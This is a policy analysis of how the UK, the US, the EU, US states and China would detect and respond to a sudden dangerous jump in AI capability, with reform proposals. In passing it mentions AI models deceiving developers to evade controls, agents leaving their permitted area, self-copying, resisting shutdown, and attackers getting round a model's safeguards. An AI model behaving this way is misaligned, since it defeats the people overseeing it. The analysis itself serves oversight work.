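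The decision is also political. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. After Brussels announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, he threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. A dispute with Washington could make the Commission more cautious, though there is no public evidence that it has delayed this case.

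Proceedings would not quickly settle whether the Act covers the break-ins, because the Commission would have to defend its view of the testing exemption against the companies' objections, possibly in court.

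## How do oversight models compare when the same event is put through each?

Suppose a developer finds that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks. None of the five oversight models guarantees that the authorities will both learn of this before release and be able to stop the release. The UK relies on voluntary testing and advice. US federal officials also depend on voluntary testing but can fall back on broad executive powers such as export controls. The EU imposes legal duties on providers and lets the Commission escalate from asking questions to banning a model from the market. Three US states require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. China registers AI services before release and plans for AI accidents much as it does for earthquakes and epidemics.

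### Incident reporting and audits in US states

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws, and the New York and Illinois laws closely resemble it. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. New York uses the same two thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

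Rules that apply only above a compute threshold may cover few models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations and about 15 between that level and the EU's lower threshold. The number is probably higher now, because the count predates GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's other large models.

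A large developer in California must publish a framework that describes the dangerous capabilities it tests for, its thresholds and its safeguards. It must follow the framework, so the state can penalise a company that doesn't add the safeguards it promised at a certain threshold. But the company chooses its own thresholds and can change them. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

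The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. California can therefore get some information about models that have no customers yet, which the EU AI Act barely covers.

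The law's findings state that incident reports help the government respond when "advanced capabilities emerge". Yet a dangerous ability is not in itself a reportable incident. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without permission, if this leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one event
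- loss of control over a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

An attack like the one on Hugging Face, with no reported injuries, would probably be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer in this way. The EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, requires a report within five days of any serious cybersecurity breach.

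The three laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report due within | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
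| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

CSIS gives 15 days for Illinois, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* give 72 hours. The Illinois penalties come from Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a leaflet by a government technology supplier.

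New York and Illinois both give developers 72 hours to report an incident, but the clock may start at different times. In Illinois, according to Skadden, it starts when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reprints a memo in which Governor Kathy Hochul described New York's 72 hours as running from the developer's determination that an incident occurred. On that wording, a developer that took three weeks to reach that conclusion would still be on time if it reported within the next 72 hours.

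Only Illinois requires audits. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea, in New York after fierce opposition. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). These audits may improve the tests that developers run, but because they are annual, auditors could miss a new ability for almost a year if it appears the week after an audit.

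California's $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size. It is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover for either. California's attorney general must also sue to collect the state's penalty.

None of the three laws lets officials stop a release. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to shut down models that exceeded certain risk levels, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the newer bills.

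A state may still hear of a dangerous capability from an employee. SB 53 protects staff who work on incident risks if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but they don't have to wait until someone is harmed. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act.

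Adapting the laws to new technology could also take time. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, but those updates take effect only if the legislature passes them. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives officials rulemaking power, which may let them update some requirements faster. Congress could override all three laws.

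### Emergency management in China

China's Emergency Response Law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases. Authorities try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, watch for signs that one is coming, work to limit the harm once it arrives, and rebuild afterwards. The government has used this system for natural disasters, severe accidents and public health incidents. In February 2025, its National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention, according to Zhang and colleagues.

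TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, adapted the four phases to AI. Its emergency guidelines of September 2025 sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyber-attacks and tampering with models. The guidelines, which are not binding, recommend that providers prepare plans, monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly in an emergency and review their response afterwards.

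This approach lets authorities settle their roles before they know which danger will arrive. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those rated less likely than once in 100,000 years. Officials who plan only for the risks on such a list could miss a sudden change in AI. A general emergency system is more likely to give them a procedure to follow, but it doesn't provide specialists who can test a model.

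China also has a binding check before release. Since 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to register them with regulators and pass a security assessment. A 2025 standard lists 31 risks for the assessment, mostly about content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. An earlier draft of the standard mentioned models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but only as long-term risks that deserved attention.

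Zhang and colleagues propose adding dangerous capabilities to this check. A company would have to define several capability thresholds above its model's current level and state which safeguards it would add at each. It would also have to test the model for catastrophic risks before registration. Regulators could let companies choose the thresholds, as California does, or prescribe safeguards for particular levels of risk.

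The proposal would make an existing checkpoint respond to capability without creating a new agency. But it covers only the first two phases and works best for dangers that someone has anticipated and can measure. Zhang and colleagues also warn that companies may underreport what they find. This concern is realistic, since only three of 13 Chinese developers in a survey they cite had published risk evaluation results.

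A case from early 2026 suggests how quickly Chinese authorities can act. Companies and local governments had begun using OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can operate other software. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning in February, and by mid-March regulators had moved to restrict the agent at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. They were concerned that it might delete or expose users' emails and data. The case shows that the state can quickly change what its own organisations use, but it does not show how the state would stop a model that outsiders could use as a weapon.

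### A dangerous ability found 14 days before release

In this hypothetical case, it is early 2027 and a large US developer plans to release a model worldwide in 14 days. In the developer's own tests, the model breaks into a well-defended network without human help. The model has harmed nobody and has not deceived its developer. Its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. The version for China replaces the US developer with a Chinese company that plans to offer the same model to the public in China.

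#### United Kingdom

The developer doesn't have to tell anyone in the UK. If it gives UK AISI access on the first day and the institute already has a suitable cyber range, the institute could probably give the developer a private result within a week. At the pace of its Zero Energy tests in November 2026, the institute would publish about three weeks after testing began, a week after the planned release.

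The developer alone decides whether to postpone the release. The institute can suggest safeguards and ministers can ask for a delay, and a developer that values its relationship with the government may well agree. If it refuses, the strongest measure left is a public warning. The institute could issue a short warning before the release, but it would then have less time to check its result.

#### US federal government

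The developer has no federal duty to report the finding either. It can ask for a review under the voluntary testing framework, and the NSA's director would probably class the model as a covered model because of its cyber capabilities. The framework allows government testers up to 30 days, so the developer would have to postpone the release to allow a full review.

The Commerce Department could go further and impose an export licence requirement, as it did on Anthropic in June 2026. That order came less than two weeks after the release of Claude Fable 5, so an order before release is possible if officials learn of the ability in the first few days. In June, the warning came from another company, but far fewer people know what a model can do before it is released. The developer also has a reason not to volunteer the information, because doing so might lead to such an order.

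#### European Union

The AI Office probably knows that the model exists, because the amount of computation used to train it triggered a notice months earlier. The new finding doesn't trigger a separate notice with a fixed deadline. The developer has to include it in its risk assessment and supply a Model Report by the day of release, though the full report can come up to 15 business days later.

The Commission could order the developer to keep the model off the EU market. By the earlier estimate, an urgent order would take 11 to 30 days from a credible warning. The office could stop the release only if it heard of the ability by day 3 and completed every step as fast as plausible. If it first learned of the ability on the day of release, the order would come on day 25 at the earliest. The Commission might also lack grounds for an interim measure, since finding a dangerous ability is not a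 breach of the Act.

The Code may delay the release before the Commission could. A signatory must not release a model whose risks it considers unacceptable. It must normally also give outside evaluators enough time, and the 20 business days deemed appropriate under the Code are twice the time left. A developer that takes these commitments seriously would postpone the release unless evaluators had already assessed the new ability.

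#### US states

The finding is not a critical safety incident under SB 53, so the 15-day and 24-hour deadlines never start. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois don't start either, because they also apply to incidents. If the developer reports on internal use every three months, a report has roughly a 15% chance of falling due within the 14 days. The report would mention the ability only if the developer had assessed the risk of using the model internally.

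No state agency tests the model, and the developer decides whether to release it. If its published framework promises safeguards at this level of cyber ability, releasing the model without them would break the law. But the developer could weaken the framework on the first day and not publish the change until about day 30, about two weeks after the release. The attorney general could sue over a breach, but the case would probably take months or years.

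#### China

A Chinese company has to register its service before offering it to the public. Fourteen days before launch, it may already have passed the security assessment, which deals mainly with other risks. The company has no fixed deadline for reporting an ability that has caused no incident. If it does report the new ability, or an official asks about it, the Cyberspace Administration of China could probably hold up the registration within days.

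Under the proposal by Zhang and colleagues, the company would have tested for this ability and planned its response before registering the model. The regulator could then require safeguards as a condition of approval. The check would still depend on the quality of the tests, because a company whose tests missed the ability could unknowingly register a dangerous model.

### The same ability found after release, in published weights

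Now suppose the developer has already published the weights, and an outside researcher discovers the ability a month later. Testing becomes easier because every institute can download the model without the developer's permission. UK AISI could start the same day, and the AI Office would not need a formal decision to gain access. Stopping people from using the model becomes much harder, since no government can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

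The UK's response would hardly change. The institute could confirm the finding, and the National Cyber Security Centre could tell organisations to improve their defences, which is useful advice whether or not the developer cooperates. In the US, the Commerce Department could try to stop the developer from distributing the model abroad, but foreign users who already had a copy could keep using it and pass it on.

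In the EU, the developer would have to reassess the risk and update its Model Report "within a reasonable amount of time". The Scientific Panel could issue a qualified alert. The Commission could order the developer to withdraw the official files, but withdrawing them would do little against criminals.

The US states would still have no incident to deal with until the model caused severe harm. Even then, the developer might not know that an attacker had used its model, and its reporting deadline would not start until it found out.

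Chinese regulators could tell state organisations to avoid the model, as they did with OpenClaw, and could probably make domestic websites remove it. Neither measure would stop an attack from abroad. An open model may also get less scrutiny in the first place, because China's rules include exemptions for open-source AI, according to an article in *Science* cited by Zhang and colleagues.

The table compares the two versions of the case. All times are estimates, and so is the assessment of court review in China.

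| Model | Trigger | Information | Decision-maker | Strongest measure | Shortest time (estimate) | Review by courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UK** before release | Developer shares the model | Institute's tests | Developer | Public warning | 1 week for a private result, 3 weeks for a full report | Little, as there is no order |
| **UK** published weights | Any credible report | Tests on a downloaded copy | Government, for its advice | Public warning and security advice | 1 to 3 weeks | Little, as there is no order |
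| **US federal** before release | Developer's request or a tip | Classified tests, other companies | Commerce Department | Export licence requirement | Days to 2 weeks after officials learn of it | Possible but untested |
| **US federal** published weights | Any credible report | Tests on a downloaded copy | Commerce Department | Limits on further distribution | Days to 2 weeks | Possible but untested |
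| **EU** before release | Model Report or a warning | Provider's report, tests | Commission | Order to keep the model off the market | 11 to 30 days after the office learns of it | Full, usually after the order |
| **EU** published weights | Qualified alert, updated report or press | Provider's report, tests | Commission | Withdrawal of official files | 11 to 30 days | Full, usually after the order |
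| **US states** before release | Release itself | Published summaries, employees | Developer, then attorney general | Penalty | Months to years | Court decides on the penalty |
| **US states** published weights | Severe harm | Incident report | Attorney general | Penalty, if there was a breach | Months to years | Court decides on the penalty |
| **China** before release | Registration | Company's assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Refusal of registration | Days after officials learn of it | Probably weak |
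| **China** published weights | Government monitoring or press | Security agencies | National regulators | Limits on domestic use | Days to weeks | Probably weak |

### Early knowledge and the power to act

The UK model offers the best chance of understanding the ability early, if the developer cooperates. The institute has specialists and tested ranges, and a company takes little legal risk by talking to it. But its findings don't automatically trigger any action. The Commerce Department can act within days but may not know that there is anything to act on.

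The EU has the clearest legal route to a ban and the right to demand almost any information it needs, but before release it has difficulty knowing when to ask. An official who happens to question the developer on day 2 could learn more than the Act's automatic triggers would reveal by day 14. The state laws have some of the shortest reporting deadlines, but these don't cover an ability that has not caused harm.

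China's registration lets officials withhold permission before anyone outside the company has the model. How useful that is depends on what the assessment covers. The EU's Model Report contains the right information but can arrive too late to prevent release.

Other countries also lack early information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries' preparations for risks from advanced AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border response exercises also lagged. The study used public information up to the end of August 2026, so it may have missed confidential channels between governments, though a developer can't rely on a channel it doesn't know about.

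In practice, the US developer would be subject to several of these oversight models at once. UK AISI could find the problem, persuade the developer to inform the US government, and leave the Commerce Department to act. An employee protected by California law could alert a federal agency. The combination is stronger than any one oversight model, but it depends on people passing on information that they may have promised to keep secret. The Commission would also have to wait if the US wanted to review an AI model before foreign governments do.

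This case is probably easier to handle than many others. Mengesha and colleagues tentatively rated existing institutions as able to handle some cyber and biological emergencies without special preparation, but less able to deal with a loss of control over AI. Governments already have cyber-defence agencies that can test a finding and publish advice, but they have much less experience with a model that resists being shut down.

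### What a fast decision can cost

A quick test can raise a false alarm. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of models at this stage have the dangerous ability, and that a test detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 dangerous and 95 harmless ones, so only about 32% of the alarms would be right. This problem is common when a danger is rare.

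A second, equally good test would make alarms more reliable. If the two tests made independent errors and officials acted only when both flagged a model, 81% of the alarms would be right. But officials would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%, and the second test might take seven of the remaining 14 days. Real tests often share flaws, such as the same unrealistic network, so the gain in accuracy would probably be smaller.

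Even accurate results can leave room for disagreement, as UK AISI's and Irregular's assessments of GPT-6 Astra did. The developer in the invented case could argue that its test network was not well defended. Mengesha and colleagues warn that disagreements over whether a model has crossed a threshold can block a coordinated response. An official with broad discretion doesn't need an agreed threshold and so avoids this delay, but companies then can't predict what will trigger an order.

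The export controls of June 2026 show how discretion can become arbitrary. Officials kept their reasoning private and never explained which changes had satisfied them. China's registration carries a similar risk, because its criteria include upholding "core socialist values". A regulator could use criteria this broad to block a model for political reasons while citing security. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on the Chinese government's conflicting roles as AI companies' regulator, investor and customer.

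Courts can correct such decisions, but the fastest measures usually take effect before a judge sees them. A developer that wins its case a year later has still lost a year of sales, and its model may be obsolete. California protects developers more by requiring the attorney general to prove a violation before collecting a penalty, but that requirement is why its law can't stop a release in 14 days. In the UK there is no order to challenge, though a mistaken public warning could still damage a company.

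How much evidence officials should wait for depends on whether they can undo the decision. A two-week delay over a false alarm costs the developer money and keeps a useful tool from security teams, but the developer can still release the model afterward. Once a developer publishes the weights, officials can't reverse the release, even if the alarm proves right. They can therefore more easily justify a short delay on weaker evidence when the weights are about to become public than when the provider could withdraw the model later.

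## Which reforms would shorten the response, and what are the objections?

Most proposals for a faster response would have companies and governments decide before a capability jump what counts as an alarm, who handles it and which measure follows. The most detailed proposals concern detection and planning. New powers to stop a model meet the most resistance, because officials could use them wrongly.

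### Reporting a broken safety claim within 24 hours

Under the EU's Code of Practice and the US state laws, providers usually have to report an incident only after a model has caused harm. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposes that the US require providers to report earlier, as soon as they learn that a released model is more dangerous than they had claimed. Ortega works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

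Before releasing an advanced model to the public, the provider would write a "national security case", in which it argues, claim by claim and with test results, that the model poses no unacceptable threat. One claim might be that the model cannot help an amateur attack a power grid. Any later event that weakens a claim would count as an incident. The provider would have to notify a government agency immediately, and no later than 24 hours after discovering the event, for instance through a 24-hour phone line. If the danger were acute, the agency would coordinate containment. Afterwards it could investigate the cause and order all relevant providers to strengthen their safeguards.

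Ortega gives the example of an attacker who uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid. The emails count as an incident because the provider had claimed that nobody could get around the model's safeguards. The provider reports them after six hours, and the agency warns the grid operator before the attack succeeds. Twenty days later, the agency starts to investigate, finds the trick that defeated the safeguards, and orders providers to test future models against it.

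The new trigger would save more time than the shorter deadline. The Code already requires a report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, so a 24-hour limit would save four days. The new trigger could apply before any breach, such as when a researcher builds a harness that lets a released model break into well-defended networks. California's law requires no report at that stage, and the Code gives the provider a "reasonable" time to update its risk assessment. If the provider had claimed that the model lacked this ability, Ortega's agency would hear of it the next day.

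The proposal borrows from three US industries where accidents can kill thousands of people. Operators in all three must report some events that harmed nobody.

| Field | Example of a reportable event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A fault that could disable a backup cooling system | 1 to 24 hours, depending on severity |
| Aviation | A fire during flight | Immediately |
| Genetic engineering | An organism escapes containment | 24 hours |
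| AI (Ortega's proposal) | Evidence against a claim in the national security case | Immediately, at most 24 hours |

In 2024, for example, a Connecticut nuclear operator notified the regulator that a plant's secondary containment had been out of order for eight hours, although there was no threat of a meltdown. Such cases show that companies can operate under a duty to report near misses, but they are weaker evidence that the duty would work for AI. Nuclear engineers have a list of the components that matter, whereas each AI provider would write its own claims.

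That gives providers a reason to claim as little as possible. Ortega suggests the agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as a claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would probably work, but it would bring the scheme closer to the pre-release approval that the US government has ruled out for its own testing framework.

Broad claims also produce more reports. For example, each major safety gap that UK AISI has found would weaken a claim that a model's safeguards are robust. Ortega expects written cases to spare the agency many false alarms, but he leaves open how strong the evidence against a claim has to be, whether the agency would have the technical skills to investigate, and how the scheme would apply to open-weights models.

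Quick notice doesn't guarantee quick action either. Among Ortega's own examples, the US closed its airspace within an hour of the first strike on the World Trade Center, but Pennsylvania's governor announced a partial evacuation around the Three Mile Island nuclear plant about 56 hours after the meltdown.

#### Incidents before release

Ortega's regime applies only to models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. He notes that providers could in principle write similar cases for internal use.

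On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance for that earlier stage, with ten practices for organisations that train and test AI agents. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A near miss is an event with a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Actions that an attacker prompted don't count, so the emails to the grid employees would fall outside the definition.

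The voluntary incident practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA could speed up detection if companies follow them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend planting decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area, and having rules for shutting agents down when a monitor fails. The agencies also ask companies to report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Because reporting is voluntary, a company that fears an export control order like the one of June 2026 may choose not to report them.

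### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator working inside an AI company could notice a jump in capabilities during training, long before the provider has to send the AI Office a Model Report. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding evaluators this way in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly supported the idea, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Both companies promised to admit evaluators, but InfoCom notes that nobody has yet agreed on basic standards for independent evaluation.

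Nuclear regulation offers a precedent. Ortega writes that after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US regulator permanently stationed at least two of its staff at every nuclear plant. Unlike those government inspectors, Amodei's evaluators would be third parties whom the company lets in and could presumably also ask to leave.

Evaluators who share an office with the people they assess may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this problem, but it takes more people, and few are qualified. Evaluators may also have signed confidentiality agreements that would stop them from telling anyone outside about a jump in capabilities, even if they discovered it on the first day. A contract can deal with this by allowing them to warn named government agencies directly.

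Embedding evaluators in developers' offices would not by itself solve UK AISI's access problem, because it would depend on developers' goodwill, as the institute's present testing does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider that testing under threat. A White House that asks companies to keep models from British testers would be unlikely to welcome British evaluators in those companies' offices.

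### Checking what providers claim

Embedded evaluators see a model's development day to day. A cheaper alternative is to verify particular claims, such as how much computation a company used and how its model scored. Mengesha and colleagues want states to have the power to verify and enforce AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. They argue that companies under commercial pressure tend to abandon voluntary restraint unless someone checks.

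Take computation first. An auditor with access to a data centre's records can estimate the training computation without relying on the provider's description of the model:

$$C \approx n \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $n$ is the number of chips, $r$ the operations each can perform per second, $u$ the share of that speed the run actually achieves, and $t$ the duration in seconds. Suppose a company uses 20,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of $10^{15}$ operations per second, at 40% of full speed:

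$$20{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}) \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25}$$

If the provider had told the AI Office that the model's training compute was below the threshold of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, its figure would be too low by a factor of at least six. An error in the assumed efficiency could not explain a gap that large, though the provider might show that it used the chips for several models.

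Auditors can also easily check test results by rerunning a sample of the tasks. If a provider reports that its model fails 80% of a set of dangerous tasks, an auditor who reruns 100 of them can estimate the true rate to within about eight percentage points, which is enough to expose a seriously misleading score. The auditor needs the same harness and token budget as the provider. The check won't reveal an ability that the tasks don't measure.

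The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September includes external audits. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* approves of letting companies choose their auditors without government licensing, which could make the rules rigid. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks its public promise. One objection is that a company can pick a lenient auditor. A ban on financial ties between companies and their auditors, as in Illinois, partly solves that problem without licensing.

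These checks still depend on access to company records. Technology that proves how chips have been used could make the checks less dependent on trust. Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the US speed up its development, partly so that rival countries could verify an agreement. The UK's AI minister has suggested that British experience in chip design could help, Infosecurity Magazine reports, though the field is still young.

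### Deciding in advance what will follow

Governments could make if-then commitments, as AI companies already do. For example, they could announce that they will require stronger safeguards if any model passes a certain cyber test. If a model passed, officials would only have to confirm the result and carry out the plan.

If officials drafted the order beforehand, they could shorten the European Commission's ordinary route by up to about a fifth. The earlier estimate for that route is 71 to 175 days, including 14 to 28 days to prepare and adopt the order, and advance drafting could save most of those 14 to 28 days. Officials would still have to collect evidence, consult the member states and hear the provider.

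Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, apply the idea to AI systems that carry out AI research. They would first specify the point at which automating this research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that the benefits of slowing research outweigh the drawbacks, so they favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger never arises.

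A threshold chosen today may measure the wrong thing next year. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) accepts that premature rules could be badly designed and hold back progress. But he thinks a mature science of AI risk could easily take decades to develop, so he recommends that companies adopt rough commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should focus less on how rigorous the first version is than on how often the company improves it.

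A company can rewrite its policy within weeks, while a change to the EU's computation threshold takes effect three to six months after adoption. But a company can also loosen a commitment just as its competitors catch up. Mengesha and colleagues point out that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. A government could hold all companies in its jurisdiction to the same commitment, which would remove some of the competitive pressure to loosen it, but not the pressure from abroad.

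### Planning for capabilities instead of predictions

Governments also need the means to carry out their decisions. For decades, defence planners have used capability-based planning, which involves working out what a government must be able to do across many possible crises, without predicting which one will happen. Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI in August 2026.

The first step was to assemble scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power through AI, biological attacks and cyber-attacks. Each class has three features with two options each, which gives eight combinations. In a cyber crisis, for instance, the harm may be intended or accidental, few or many actors may have the dangerous capability, and the AI may act alone or with human approval. The aim is variety, because a list of likely scenarios tends to reflect current worries. For example, 12 of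 the 15 scenarios behind a US list of emergency capabilities from the 2000s concerned terrorism.

They then defined each capability as an action on a target, such as containing a model's deployment. For every pair of capability and scenario, raters answer three questions:

- Does the scenario call for the capability?
- Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

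They also rate its effectiveness and its side effects on a scale from 1 to 3. A government can then rank the capabilities by a rule of its choice. The "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability $c$ is useful and does not do serious damage elsewhere:

$$N(c) = \left|\{\,s : A_{cs} = 1,\ E_{cs} \geq 2,\ X_{cs} \leq 2\,\}\right|$$

where $A_{cs}$ is 1 if scenario $s$ calls for the capability, $E_{cs}$ is its effectiveness and $X_{cs}$ the severity of its side effects.

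In the pilot study, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only response capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment met it in 32%, more than any other capability. This is plausible, because coordination helps in almost any emergency but doesn't replace the ability to switch the model off.

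The numbers deserve little weight, since nobody rated a capability more than twice. A full version with 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios would need 1,820 ratings from each complete set of raters, and the experts who could supply them are the people who test models. The method also doesn't cover when a government should start to invest or act. But some of the advice is easy enough to follow without the full study. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each class of crisis and checking which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would work in an emergency. The UK could build this into its National Capabilities Assessment, which in 2026 covered 23 general response capabilities. No British body is yet responsible for working out which AI capabilities the departments need between them.

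#### Crisis exercises

Exercises show whether such a plan works. Mengesha and colleagues cite research by Chatham House, a British think tank, which found that governments built their response networks during the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyber-attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, rather than beforehand. Regular exercises would let officials at UK AISI, the AI Office and the companies meet before they have to make an urgent decision together.

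Exercises would also let the AI Office measure delays instead of guessing at them. The office could rehearse an urgent order against a fictional model and time each step, from the first warning to a signed decision. If consulting the member states took three weeks, the office would know to shorten that step first.

The usual objection to exercises is that governments rehearse the wrong crisis. Pandemic influenza topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Changing the scenario each time makes this mistake less likely. Exercises also take specialists away from testing, so a small office may manage only one or two a year.

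### Emergency powers in the UK

A lead institution can do little if it has no power to stop a model. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has proposed emergency powers for AI crises. A government would need them, for instance, to shut down rented computers that a model had copied itself onto.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament debated in the autumn of 2026, takes a different approach. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Ministers would set the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry. Miller, in *Cyber security*, writes that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control"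 of an AI agent. That would speed up the review of an incident but would not let officials switch off the agent.

Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks the clause does too little, because companies would report near misses voluntarily if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) objects instead that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both criticisms can be right, since a vaguely worded clause may catch few incidents and still leave ministers free to use it widely.

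Others have tried to go further. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, and that Lord Birt proposed a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government rejected. An executive at the software company Okta asked the government to consider kill switches for AI agents. A British shutdown power would have limited reach, because it would work best on computers in the UK and most leading models run elsewhere.

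#### Best practice instead of mandates

UK AISI has not asked for such powers. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wanted to develop technical practices with the companies. These practices could later form the basis of formal standards. The institute explained that AI progress had outpaced several existing practices and that risks now arise earlier, while companies are still developing their models. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the result as guidance on gaps in training and evaluation.

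The institute can update non-binding guidance without waiting for Parliament, and issuing it doesn't risk losing the cooperation the institute relies on for access to models. But companies can ignore the guidance without penalty, and the companies that most need it are the most likely to do so.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, made a similar point about the government's wider plans, announced the same day. She objected that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers (ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, whom she called the "victims", and not to AI companies. The amendment of 19 October, a week later, addressed part of her criticism but left AI companies' duties to be set by future rules.

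### A US safety board and stronger EU enforcement

In the US, a bill by Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner would create an AI Safety Board. The board's name resembles that of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes with full access to flight logs, maintenance records and staff. The NTSB cannot make rules, so the aviation regulator does so afterwards, as when it required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

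If the AI board worked the same way, it would mainly improve the review step. Companies might speak more openly to investigators who cannot fine them, and the findings would reach the whole industry. The board would not stop a dangerous release, and lessons can take a long time to become rules. After the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the regulator started a research programme that led to new fire safety rules only in 1980. An AI board would need another agency that could act on its findings within weeks.

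The EU can already order measures, but the legal basis of its interim measures is open to challenge. Parliament and the Council could remove the doubt by writing the power into the AI Act, as they did in the Digital Services Act. They could also extend the power to dangerous models whose providers have broken no rule. This extension would help more in a capability jump, but providers could fairly complain that the Commission might ban a product they had tested properly. Limiting each order to a short period and guaranteeing a quick court hearing would make the extension easier to accept. Amending the Act would take many months and might reopen provisions that the Commission's critics want to weaken.

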